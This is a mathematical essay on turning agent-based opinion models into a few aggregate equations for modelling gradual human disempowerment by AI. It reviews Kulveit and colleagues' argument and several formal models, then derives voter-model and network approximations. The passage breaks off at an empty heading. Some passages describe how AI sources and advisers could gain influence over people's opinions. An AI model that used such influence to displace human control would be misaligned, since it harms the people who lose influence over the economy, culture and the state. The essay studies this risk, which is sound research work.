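# Reducing opinion models to a few cultural variables for models of gradual disempowerment

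## What would a model of gradual disempowerment need from a model of opinions?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps in the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), without a single moment of takeover. The three systems affect one another, so a mathematical model needs equations in which all three change together. Economists and political scientists already use totals and averages that could go into such equations, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. Culture is harder to include because the detailed models of how beliefs spread are computer simulations that follow every person in an artificial population, often thousands of people, and a system of equations with a separate opinion for each person would be too large to analyse. Physicists and mathematicians have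 methods for replacing such a population with one or a few numbers. Whether those methods give a usable account of culture depends on which facts about people's opinions matter to the economy and the state.

### The disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that large social systems mostly produce things that people want. The paper calls this alignment and traces it to two causes. People deliberately steer the systems by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering,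 and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

If AI systems replace human labour and thinking, both causes weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, much as governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. In culture, an ideology that ruined the community holding it used to disappear with that community. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas without needing human believers would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues also expect these systems to speed up cultural change.

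Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the three systems can do harm as easily as they can keep each system in check. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence policy and public attitudes. They add that fixing a problem in one system can move it to another. If the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, the state gains economic leverage over its citizens, and citizens lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. Nobody has to plan this, since firms, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to hand more over to AI.

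Four of the six links that Kulveit and colleagues describe run into or out of culture:

| Link | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Advertising and sponsorship; firms that buy media outlets and platforms; wealth as a mark of success |
| State to culture | Laws on expression; school curricula; public funding for the arts, national holidays and monuments |
| Culture to state | Votes that follow public opinion; polarising stories that destroy a shared picture of events; pressure from below, up to revolution; the beliefs of political elites |
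| Culture to economy | What people buy; which careers they seek; stigma that stops an industry from hiring talented people |

The remaining two links connect the economy and the state directly, through lobbying and campaign money in one direction and regulation, taxes and property law in the other.

Culture's effects on other parts of society depend on different features of opinion. An election depends on which side the majority takes. A stigma against an industry can harm it even if few people share the stigma, provided they are the people with the skills it needs. Polarising stories matter because they widen the distance between groups, whatever the average opinion is. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects. They argue in prose and with a diagram of arrows, and the one curve they model concerns wages.

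### Models that follow each person

An agent-based model simulates each person (an "agent") and the rules by which that person changes opinion. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a well-known example, Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of the dissemination of culture. Each agent has a position on a grid and a list of cultural traits, and neighbours exchange traits depending on how similar they already are.

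Three rules recur in the literature on opinions. In the voter model, every agent holds one of two opinions and, at random moments, copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. In bounded confidence models, opinions are points on a scale, and two agents' opinions move closer only if they are already close enough, so a population can settle into separate camps that no longer affect each other. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent repeatedly averages its contacts' opinions with its own initial opinion. Disagreement can last indefinitely because the initial opinions always keep some weight.

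The same opinion model can produce very different societies. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulated people on a network who take turns sending and receiving information. The population ended up with one common ground, separate common grounds in several clusters, or none, depending on the setting of the interactions and the information available to share.

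Chance affects every run, so to explain a result the researcher has to run the simulation many times with the same settings, then change one and start again. *Modelling cultural evolution* warns that complexity and randomness can make the outcomes of such simulations hard to understand or predict, and that interpreting them often takes extensive sensitivity analysis. A disempowerment model would have even more settings to test, because it would also include an economy and a state.

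### Equations for a few totals

The alternative is to follow an aggregate, a number computed from all the agents' opinions. Suppose a dominant source (one broadcaster, platform or AI system that directly reaches a large part of the population) promotes some position. The share of people who hold that position, *x*, is an aggregate. It measures source alignment, which is different from alignment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense because everyone may agree with a source that serves them badly.

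Let the source win over a fraction *b* of the people who disagree each week, and let a fraction *q* of those who agree drop the position. Then

dx/dt = b(1 − x) − qx.

This differential equation gives the rate at which *x* changes for any current value of *x*. The aggregate is now a state variable because it has its own equation. Setting the rate to zero gives the resting value, b/(b + q). If *b* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.03, source alignment settles at 40%, and half of any gap from that level closes in about 14 weeks.

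The main attraction of having few variables is that an analyst can understand the model without simulating it. In a small system, the analyst can find all the resting states, determine which are stable, and see how they move when a parameter changes. A computer solves such a system in a fraction of a second, so testing thousands of parameter settings takes little time. There are also fewer rates to estimate, which helps because data on culture are limited.

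The example is easy because each person decides alone. If people copy their friends, the change in *x* can depend on who knows whom, and *x* doesn't contain that information. The modeller then needs a closure, an assumption that expresses the missing information in terms of the aggregates already in the model.

A coupled model of disempowerment would have cultural variables *C*, economic variables *E* and political variables *P*, each of which could be one number or several:

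dC/dt = F(C, E, P)
dE/dt = G(C, E, P)
dP/dt = J(C, E, P)

Advertising money enters the first equation through *E*, and censorship enters it through *P*. Consumer taste enters the second equation through *C*, and the vote enters the third, also through *C*.

Reducing an opinion model to *C* therefore has two requirements. The present values of *C*, *E* and *P* must determine how *C* changes, and *C* must include whatever feature of opinion the other two equations use. An aggregate can meet one requirement perfectly and fail the other. Suppose opinions on banning some use of AI range from 0 to 1, and whenever two people talk, they move towards each other by equal amounts. The average opinion then never changes, so the equation dC/dt = 0 predicts it without error. But the average doesn't determine how many people would vote for a ban. If people vote for it when their opinion exceeds 0.6, support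 is zero in a population where everyone is at 0.5 and 50% in one where half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, although both have the same average. The share who would vote for the ban today has the opposite problem. It is what a political equation needs, but it doesn't determine next year's share, which depends on how many of the others are close to changing their minds.

### What the formal models of 2026 contain

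Several papers published in 2026 put parts of the argument into equations. The most worked-out is a model of lost skills. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow human capability *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People learn by doing the tasks they keep (the first term) and forget the skills behind the tasks they hand over (the second). Delegation grows when the AI's capability *K* exceeds the human's, and through social pressure, which depends on the average delegation D̄ in the population. While *K* is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and full delegation with no skill. At *K* = 1, full skill with no delegation stops being stable.

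The last term is the nearest thing in this literature to a reduction of social influence. Park and colleagues set D̄ equal to *D*, a mean-field approximation that treats everyone as meeting a random sample of the whole population. They wrote the equations first and built an agent simulation from them afterwards, so they did not derive the term from a model of individuals. In the simulation, skills collapse at a *K* of about 0.85 instead of 1. Park and colleagues attribute this to random fluctuations that push agents into collapse early, but the simulation also includes occasional AI failures and a limit on the range of tasks AI can do, which could also contribute to the difference. Their main fit to data, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, so it is weak evidence about AI.

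*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses three variables: human cognition, the quality of the shared stock of data, and the capability of AI models. People supply the data, the data train the models, and reliance on the models erodes cognition. The paper reports that the good equilibrium loses stability beyond a critical level of reliance, but the printed equations do not support this. Reliance is a constant that the modeller picks, and for any fixed positive value the system is linear with a single equilibrium, which is stable by a standard test. AI capability also does not appear in the equation for cognition, so the loop is not closed. Wu and colleagues describe the model as minimal and conceptual.

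Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, comes closest in ambition. Sahoo's abstract describes mechanisms that operate across economic, political and cultural systems, but the formal model has no separate equation for any of the three. It tracks the capacity of institutions to contest AI recommendations, the degree of delegation, and the amplification of whatever is attracting attention, which Sahoo treats as an external input. Each year capacity shrinks by 8% times the degree of delegation, and by a further 9% if it goes unused. No term lets capacity grow, so the irreversibility that Sahoo reports after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case is built into the equation. Sahoo chose aggregate equations over agents because they are easier to analyse, and leaves an agent-based version to future work.

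Other papers supply smaller pieces. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) couples two human capacities to an AI variable to study when AI raises both, lowers both, or raises one at the expense of the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, explicitly as shorthand. A second paper by Sahoo, *Memetic Capture* (2026), proposes an index of human influence over culture but gives no equation for how the index changes.

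*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and one AI adviser. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have without it. The adviser's messages can raise ε, so an adviser with some influence can use it to gain more. One could build a population from individuals who follow this rule, but the model does not include one.

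None of these models derives its cultural equation from a model of individual agents, and we know of no other published model that does. Most of them use skill and cognition in place of culture as Kulveit and colleagues mean it, which is the beliefs, values and practices that people hold and pass on.

### The complaint about missing mechanisms

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified" and argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers to society's decline. Historically, disruptive technology has met organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, and people to react to what they believe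 AI will do, possibly long before it does it.

The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss counter-pressures and argue that these can backfire. What neither side offers is any estimate of strength, and here even a crude model helps. Let *c* and *e* be small departures of culture and the economy from a resting state, counted as positive when human influence falls:

dc/dt = −r₁c + k₁e
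de/dt = −r₂e + k₂c

Each system recovers by itself at a rate *r* and pushes the other with a strength *k*. When both pushes are positive, departures from the resting state grow without outside help if k₁k₂ is greater than r₁r₂, and die away if it is smaller. If both recovery rates are 0.1 a year, r₁r₂ is 0.01. Departures then die away with pushes of 0.05 and 0.15, whose product is 0.0075, but run away with pushes of 0.08 and 0.15, whose product is 0.012. If people respond to economic displacement by turning against AI, as Jedlička expects, k₁ is negative and a runaway is impossible; the two systems return to rest, perhaps after some swings. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the sign and size of a few numbers, at least near a resting state, the only place where a linear test like this is valid.

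The conflict could still fail to show up at all in a single cultural number. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, facing a bloc of "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it. If both grow at the same pace, average opinion about AI stays the same while the country heads for a confrontation. A model could represent this if it also tracked polarization, the degree to which opinions form separate camps whose members think alike. A model with a set of equations for each country could represent the different paths countries take.

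Other parts of the critique apply to any such model. Equations cannot predict a one-off decision or accident that changes the course of history, and they include only the mechanisms that the modellers thought of. Publishing a forecast of disempowerment might also mobilise the people who read it, which would change the rates the model had estimated.

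## When can one number replace a population of agents?

The share of people who agree with a source can replace the whole population in a model if that share alone determines how fast it changes. Whether it does depends on how people change their minds. Both cases appear in a model small enough to solve by hand.

### A population with one dominant source

Take as a standing example a population of N people, each of whom holds one of two positions on some question. A dominant source promotes one of the two. Three kinds of event can change a person's position:

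- At rate *h*, the person picks another member of the population at random and copies that member's position.
- At rate *b*, the person adopts the source's position.
- At rate *a*, the person reconsiders independently and picks a position by tossing a coin.

All rates are per week.

Without the source, this is the noisy voter model. According to *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (Carro, Toral and San Miguel, 2016), researchers in at least four fields, including the chemistry of catalysts and herding in financial markets, studied it largely unaware of one another. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993), the economist Alan Kirman used a version of it to explain why ants with two identical food sources crowd around one of them and after a while turn to the other.

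Physicists usually represent a source by "zealots", agents who never change position but whom others can copy. Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2017), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, showed that adding zealots to a population has exactly the same effect as making people switch more readily to the zealots' side. *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (2016) similarly replaces zealots with a broadcaster that reaches many people at once. In the standing example, zealots who make up 2% of the people someone might copy have the same effect as a source with *b* = 0.02*h*. A constant *b* is a crude description of persuasion, because it gives someone who has ignored the source for years the same chance of conversion as someone who left its side last week.

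As before, *x* is the share of people who agree with the source. A person who disagrees can switch by copying someone who agrees (rate *hx*), through the source (rate *b*), or through the half of the coin tosses that favour the source (rate *a*/2). There are N(1 − x) such people, so the number who agree rises by one at the rate

N(1 − x)(hx + b + a/2).

A person who agrees can switch by copying someone who disagrees or through the other half of the coin tosses, so the number falls by one at the rate

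Nx[h(1 − x) + a/2].

Both expressions contain the same copying term, Nhx(1 − x). Someone who disagrees is exactly as likely to copy someone who agrees as the other way round, so copying moves individuals back and forth without moving the average. Subtracting the second rate from the first and dividing by N gives

dx/dt = b + a/2 − (a + b)x.

The resting value is (b + a/2)/(a + b). With *a* and *b* both at 0.02, it is 0.75, and any gap from that level halves in about 17 weeks. The 25% of agents who disagree with the source keep changing, because the source converts some of them and coin tosses add others.

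Strictly, the equation describes the average of *x* over many runs of the simulation, and it is exact for a population of any size. It has the same form as an equation for people who decide alone, so the amount of copying doesn't change the average, although it affects how far a single run strays from it.

### Lumpability

A population of 100 people with two possible positions has 2^100 detailed states, about 10^30, but the number who agree with the source, *x*, takes only 101 values. An analyst can follow *x* alone without losing any information about its future if the model is lumpable, meaning that all detailed states with the same *x* have the same total rate of moving to each of the other values of *x*. The next change in *x* then depends only on its present value, so knowing who holds which position, or how the population got there, would not improve the forecast.

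*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the condition with a textbook example about the weather in the Land of Oz. A sunny day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal chances. The chance of sun the next day is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so a forecaster who cares only about sunny and bad weather can merge rain and snow into one state. Merging sun and rain does not work, because the chance of snow the next day is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

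In agent models, lumpability follows from symmetry. In *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, Banisch and Lima (2012) consider swaps of agents that leave every interaction probability unchanged. If everyone has the same rates and is equally likely to meet everyone else, any two people can change places without affecting any rate. A series of such swaps turns any state in which 75 of 100 people agree into any other such state, so the number who agree must rise and fall at the same total rates in all of them, as lumpability requires. Kirman's ants also satisfy this condition because they are identical and any ant can recruit any other, so the number at one food source describes the colony completely.

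Banisch and Lima stress how restrictive this is. In a population of three, removing the link between two of the people is enough to break the symmetry, and real societies lack most of their possible links. Atay and colleagues conclude that an exact reduction to one aggregate is the exception among agent-based models. They also describe a way to measure the error of a reduction. The modeller simulates a detailed state forward and computes the aggregate at the end, then computes the aggregate at the start and moves it forward with its own equation. The error is the largest difference between the two results over all the starting states of interest. A modeller who can tolerate an error of that size does not need exact lumpability.

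### Unequal exposure to the source

Suppose half of the population never encounters the source (*b* = 0) and the other half encounters it twice as often as before (*b* = 0.04). The average *b* is still 0.02, and everyone still mixes with everyone.

The value of *x* no longer determines how *x* changes. Suppose 60% of the population agrees with the source. If that consists of 80% of the exposed half and 40% of the unexposed half, *x* grows by 0.2 percentage points a week. If it consists of 40% of the exposed half and 80% of the unexposed half, *x* grows by 1 point a week, because the source reaches many more people it can still persuade. The equation with the average *b* gives 0.6 points in both cases. An analyst who had watched *x* for a year could predict its growth better than one who knew only its present value, because past values help show how agreement is split between the two halves.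 Atay and colleagues describe this dependence on the past as memory that appears when a modeller aggregates over unequal agents.

Two variables repair the problem. Let *x*₁ be the share who agree in the unexposed half, *x*₂ the share in the exposed half, and *x* their average:

dx₁/dt = (a/2)(1 − 2x₁) + h(x − x₁)
dx₂/dt = 0.04(1 − x₂) + (a/2)(1 − 2x₂) + h(x − x₂)

People within each half are interchangeable, so the symmetry argument applies to the pair of counts. For 100 people, the pair can take 51 × 51 = 2,601 values, which is more than 101 but far fewer than 2^100.

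If nobody copies, the unexposed half settles at 0.5 and the exposed half at 0.833. The population as a whole settles at 0.667, but the single equation predicts 0.75, overstating source alignment by about 8 percentage points. The error arises because influence has diminishing returns. Increasing *b* from 0 to 0.02 raises the resting value from 0.5 to 0.75, while increasing it from 0.02 to 0.04 adds only 0.083. *On the effect of heterogeneity in stochastic interacting-particle systems* (Lafuerza and Toral, 2012) shows that when agents do not interact, the population's average is the average of the individual resting values. This generally differs from the resting value of an average individual.

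Copying shrinks the error:

| Copying rate *h* | Unexposed half | Exposed half | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| Single equation with average *b* | | | 0.750 |

With these values of *a* and *b*, the population average settles at 0.75 minus a quarter of the gap between the halves. Copying spreads the source's position from people who hear it to people who do not, which narrows the gap. The copying rate therefore affects the average when exposure differs, though it cancels out when everyone is alike. If each half copies only its own members, the gap does not narrow and the average stays at 0.667 however large *h* is.

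Simulations by Khalil and colleagues fit this pattern. They let zealots influence only some of 200 agents and approximated the result by spreading that influence evenly over all of them. The approximation correctly predicted when the population would spend most of its time near unanimity and when it would stay divided. The agents copied one another far more often than they copied a zealot or changed position independently, which corresponds to the rows with a high *h*. The result therefore doesn't justify averaging over exposure in a population where people rarely influence each other.

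Some differences between people don't change the resting value. Lafuerza and Toral extended Kirman's model so that agents copied some members more than others, and the average still settled at one half. The same holds in the standing example if the source reaches everyone equally. Everyone then has the same chance of agreeing with the source at rest, so whom people copy doesn't affect the average. But *x* rises faster if the most copied people are convinced first.

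Real exposure comes in more than two levels, and a modeller may want a separate equation for each. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) covers the case where every agent has its own parameter. If each type keeps its own equation, the mean-square error in the predicted resting share falls in inverse proportion to population size. This holds for identical agents if the equations return to their resting state quickly, but for unequal agents, a change in one agent must also have only a small and fading effect on the total. Ying reports that ChatGPT produced most of the proofs and that the author then verified them.

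Finding the resting value takes less computation than finding the full path. With well-mixed copying, a person with exposure *b*ᵢ agrees with the source with probability (bᵢ + a/2 + hx)/(bᵢ + a + h), and *x* must equal the average of this probability over the population. That is one equation with one unknown, however many levels of exposure there are. A coupled model can use the resting value if opinions settle much faster than anything else changes. Otherwise it needs the separate equations.

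### Copying that takes more than one person

In the running example, meeting one person who disagrees can be enough to change someone's mind. Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model*, make the pull of the other side proportional to a power of its size. Someone who disagrees with the source then switches through copying at rate *hx*^*q* instead of *hx*. (Here *q* is an exponent, not the rate of dropping a position, as it was earlier.) If *q* is 2, a person checks two random people and switches only if both hold the opposite position. Researchers studying language competition have fitted values of *q* above 1 to some of their data, while work on social impact theory, a psychological theory of how groups persuade, has also considered values below 1.

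With the source and independent reconsideration added, the equation becomes

dx/dt = h[(1 − x)x^q − x(1 − x)^q] + b(1 − x) + (a/2)(1 − 2x).

When *q* differs from 1, the gains and losses from copying no longer cancel. Suppose 70% of people agree with the source and *q* is 2. Per unit of *h*, copying adds 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147 of the population to those who agree and removes 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, so copying enlarges the majority.

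Everyone is still interchangeable, so the number who agree still satisfies lumpability exactly, but the equation for the average fails. Suppose that half of many simulation runs are at *x* = 0.4 and the other half at 0.8. Copying then raises *x* by 0.024*h* on average. Putting the average, 0.6, into the equation gives 0.048*h*, twice as much. The correct rate depends on the averages of *x*, *x*² and *x*³, and the equations for the averages of *x*² and *x*³ contain still higher powers, so the list of equations never ends. Khalil and colleagues show that in the model with ordinary copying, the equation for the average of each power contains only that power and lower ones, so a finite list is enough.

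The mean-field approximation, in which everyone meets a random sample of the population, cuts the list short. It replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages (*A Heterogeneous Out-of-Equilibrium Nonlinear q-Voter Model with Zealotry*, 2016), so the equation above becomes an equation for the average itself. The approximation is accurate when the runs stay close together, as they usually do in a large population that starts from one value of *x*, and inaccurate when they spread out. Atay and colleagues point out that many models of brain regions also rely on it, applying a single neuron's response curve to the average voltage of thousands of neurons, which is generally wrong when the curve is not a straight line.

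Nonlinear copying also allows a population to settle in more than one place. For *q* = 2 and no source, the equation factors into

dx/dt = (2x − 1)[hx(1 − x) − a/2].

The rate is zero at *x* = 1/2, and also wherever x(1 − x) = a/(2h). Since x(1 − x) is never larger than 1/4, the second condition gives two further resting states only if *a* is below *h*/2:

x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2a/h).

With *a* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.1, the population has stable resting states at 0.89 and 0.11, and an unstable one at the even split between them, so a majority of 51% tends to grow to 89%. If *h* falls below 0.04, coin tosses undo majorities faster than copying builds them, and the even split becomes the only resting state.

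With nonlinear copying, two populations with identical rates can end up with opposite majorities because their averages started on different sides of one half. A strong enough source, however, removes the stable state that opposes it. Ordinary copying cannot produce opposite majorities from identical rates, because its equation for the average always has only one equilibrium. Building a model of disempowerment on ordinary copying therefore means assuming that opinions cannot lock in on their own.

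The result does not depend on the coin tosses. *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (Mobilia, 2015) replaced them with an equal number of zealots on each side. For *q* = 2, there were still two stable majorities as long as each side's zealots made up less than a quarter of the population. Peralta and colleagues found that any exponent above 1 allows two stable majorities if independent changes are rare enough. With exponents above 5, an even split is also stable over a range of rates of independent change.

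When there are two stable majorities, the average over many runs can fail to describe any single run. If half of the runs are at 0.89 and half at 0.11, the average is 0.5, a state that none of them occupies. A single run can also cross from one majority to the other by chance. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a simulation of 50 agents who are likely to switch when at least half of the population is in the opposite state. In that simulation, the number of active agents is enough to identify the current majority. The paper then divides a larger population into four loosely connected blocks, each of which can settle on its own majority. There are up to 16 combinations, and in six of them about half of the agents are active, so the share of active agents in the whole population is not enough to distinguish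 those six.

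## What changes when people hear mainly from their own contacts?

So far, anyone in the standing example could copy anyone else. Real people mostly copy friends, relatives, colleagues and the accounts they follow. People with more contacts get copied more often, and some have far more than others. Because copying leaves two contacts with the same opinion, people also agree with their contacts more than they would with a random sample of the population. The model therefore needs a weighted average in addition to *x* to account for unequal numbers of contacts, and a count of the ties between people who disagree to account for local agreement.

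### People with many contacts

Heterogeneous mean-field theory puts everyone with the same number of contacts into one group and gives each group its own equation. Each encounter is still with someone newly drawn at random, but people with more contacts are drawn more often.

Let nₖ be the share of the population with *k* contacts, xₖ the share of that group who agree with the source, and *m* the average number of contacts. Someone who picks one of their own contacts at random reaches a person with *k* contacts with probability k·nₖ/m. The chance that this contact agrees with the source is therefore

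ω = (1/m) Σ k nₖ xₖ,

the contact-weighted share. With copying alone, each group moves towards it:

dxₖ/dt = h(ω − xₖ).

Multiplying each group's equation by k·nₖ/m and summing over the groups gives dω/dt = h(ω − ω) = 0. Multiplying by nₖ instead gives dx/dt = h(ω − x). So copying leaves the contact-weighted share ω unchanged on average, as Sood and Redner showed in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* (2005), while the plain share x moves towards ω.

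Suppose a tenth of the population has 45 contacts each and everyone else has 5. Each group then has half of the total contacts. If all the well-connected people agree with the source and nobody else does, *x* is 0.1 but ω is 0.5. Copying alone then raises *x* to 0.5 on average, although the source has persuaded nobody new. In an extreme case described by Sood and Redner, the person at the centre of a star network disagrees with everyone else, yet there is a 50% chance that everyone ends up with that person's opinion.

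The weights depend on who starts the exchange. In the voter model, a person looks at a contact and copies that contact's opinion. In the invasion process, a person sends an opinion to a random contact, who adopts it, so well-connected people receive more opinions and lose their own more often. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, calculated the chance that one newcomer with a slightly more persuasive opinion converts the whole population. That chance is proportional to the newcomer's number of contacts in the voter model and inversely proportional to it in the invasion process. A modeller of a platform therefore needs to know whether its users mostly look up opinions or have opinions sent to them.

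A source can exploit unequal contacts. The table uses the same population, with *a* = 0.02, *h* = 0.1 and an average *b* of 0.02 in every row.

| Who hears the source | *b* for those people | Share who agree, *x* | Contact-weighted share, ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| The best-connected tenth | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.866 |
| A random tenth | 0.2 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Everyone but the best-connected tenth | 0.022 | 0.691 | 0.669 |

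Influence has diminishing returns, so concentrating on a random tenth of people wastes effort. Concentrating on the best-connected tenth more than makes up for this, because half of all copying is from them. The gain depends on copying. If *h* were zero, the second row would give only 0.545. If copying were very fast, a single equation would work again, but it would use the contact-weighted average of *b*, which is 0.10 in the second row, and *x* would settle at 0.917. Audience figures that count every person equally can therefore understate a source's influence.

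When the source reaches everyone equally, a modeller doesn't need an equation for every group. Two are enough:

dω/dt = b + a/2 − (a + b)ω
dx/dt = b + a/2 − (a + b)x + h(ω − x)

Carro and colleagues found that when some people have more contacts than others, present values of *x* correlate differently with past ones. An analyst with a long record of *x* could therefore, in principle, estimate this inequality without seeing the network. In *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of the noisy voter model*, Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018) simulated a population in which one person in 24 had 50 contacts and the rest had two. As the time between values grew, the correlation fell quickly at first and then slowly. When everyone had four contacts, it fell only slowly.

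### Ties between people who disagree

Heterogeneous mean-field theory ignores that contacts have often copied each other's opinions. The pair approximation accounts for this by tracking a second variable, ρ, the share of ties that connect two people with different opinions (active links). If everyone mixes with everyone, ρ equals 2x(1 − x), the opinion diversity of the whole population.

*Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (Vazquez and Eguíluz, 2008) derives an equation for ρ in the voter model. The derivation is easiest to follow if all *N* people have the same number of contacts, *m*, and copying is the only influence.

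1. *The chance that a contact disagrees.* There are Nm/2 ties, of which ρNm/2 are active. Each active link has one end at a person who agrees with the source, and these people have xNm tie ends altogether. A random contact of someone who agrees therefore disagrees with probability ρ/(2x). For someone who disagrees with the source, the chance that a contact holds the other position is ρ/(2(1 − x)).
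2. *The effect of one change of mind.* If a person with *n* active links changes position, those *n* ties become inactive and the other m − n become active. The number of active links changes by m − 2n.
3. *The likely value of n.* Someone who changes position by copying has at least one active link, the one to the person copied. The approximation treats the other m − 1 contacts as independent of one another, given the person's own position. For someone who agreed with the source, *n* is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ/(2x) on average, and the number of active links changes by m − 2 − (m − 1)ρ/x.
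4. *The total.* People who agree with the source change position hNρ/2 times a week, and so do people who disagree. Adding the two effects and dividing by the number of ties gives

dρ/dt = (2hρ/m)[m − 2 − (m − 1)ρ/(2x(1 − x))].

For *m* above 2, ρ settles at

ρ = [(m − 2)/(m − 1)] · 2x(1 − x).

When opinion is evenly split (*x* = 0.5), the probability that a person and one of their contacts disagree is 0.444 if people have ten contacts and 0.333 if they have four, compared with 0.5 in a well-mixed population. People with four contacts therefore meet disagreement a third less often than the overall split of opinion suggests.

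Physicists call this value quasi-stationary because in a finite population *x* still changes at random until everyone agrees, and ρ changes with it. In simulations of 10,000 agents with averages of 3 to 30 contacts, Vazquez and Eguíluz found that the ratio of ρ to x(1 − x) fluctuated around the predicted value almost from the start. The formula depends on the average number of contacts but not on how much that number varies between agents.

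In the standing example, the source and the coin tosses also change people's positions, whatever their contacts think. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for these changes adds

a + 2b(1 − x) − 2(a + b)ρ

to the equation for ρ. With *a* and *b* at 0.02, *h* at 0.1 and four contacts each, *x* settles at 0.75 as before and ρ at 0.30. That is between the 0.25 that copying alone would produce and the 0.375 of a well-mixed population, because independent changes break up groups of like-minded contacts.

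Here ρ has no effect on *x*, since ordinary copying moves equally many people in both directions whatever ρ is. But ρ still describes something that *x* leaves out, because two societies where 75% of people agree with the source may have very different shares of friendships that cross the divide. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about losing a shared picture of events concerns this kind of separation.

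A source also complicates the derivation when some people have more contacts than others. Vazquez and Eguíluz assumed that the holders of each opinion have the same number of contacts on average. They confirmed this numerically for the plain voter model but warned that it fails if one opinion has an advantage. *Biased-voter model* (2022), which studies how far a small group can persuade a population, therefore uses three variables: the plain share, the contact-weighted share and the active links.

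### Local agreement and lock-in

Active links do affect *x* if copying takes two different contacts who both hold the opposite opinion. The contribution of copying to dx/dt is then

h(ρ²/4)(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)).

If ρ is two thirds of its well-mixed value, copying pushes the majority upwards only four ninths as strongly as it would in a well-mixed population. People in the minority tend to have like-minded contacts, so fewer of them meet two opponents in a row.

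In a well-mixed population, two opposite majorities are possible when *a* is below *h*/2. Jędrzejewski (2017), in *Pair approximation for the q-voter model with independence on complex networks*, derived the corresponding threshold for a network. In the notation of the standing example without a source, it is

a < (h/2)[(m − 2)/(m − 1)]².

The limit is 0.395*h* for ten contacts and 0.222*h* for four. With *a* = 0.02, opinions can lock in when *h* exceeds 0.04 in a well-mixed population, 0.051 with ten contacts and 0.09 with four. A modeller who ignores the network would therefore predict lock-in for some populations that don't have it.

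Networks also change the exponent at which an even split can be stable alongside the two majorities. In their paper on nonlinear copying, Peralta and colleagues found that this exponent rises from 5 to 6.14 when everyone has 15 contacts, and to 6.33 when the average is about the same but some people have many more contacts than others.

### Returning to one equation

If ρ settles much faster than *x* moves, a modeller can replace it with the value it would reach if *x* stood still, a step called adiabatic elimination. Vazquez and Eguíluz used it to obtain an equation for the random movements of *x* alone, with the same form as in a well-mixed population but different constants. In the two-contact rule, near an even split, elimination amounts to multiplying *h* by a factor of (2ρ)², where ρ is the settled value. This lowers the effective copying rate by a proportion that varies with *a* and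 *h*, because the settled value depends on both. For ten contacts, the factor is 0.79 at the threshold for lock-in and falls towards 0.56 as independent reconsideration becomes rare.

Peralta and colleagues avoid eliminating ρ in their work on the noisy voter model because the elimination works only over a limited range. In the running example with four contacts, ρ returns to rest at a rate of about 0.22 per week and *x* at 0.04, so eliminating ρ causes little error. But if *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.02, ρ returns at about 0.115 per week, less than three times as fast as *x*.

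Their alternative treats the number of active links and the share who agree in each contact group as separate random quantities. They look for a curve that the population approaches quickly and then moves along slowly, and calculate the fluctuations around it. From this calculation, they found that simply extending Vazquez and Eguíluz's treatment to the noisy model is an error, because that treatment assumes that the plain and contact-weighted shares fluctuate alike. This assumption is a good approximation when people only copy, but not when they often reconsider independently and have unequal numbers of contacts.

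### Accuracy against simulations

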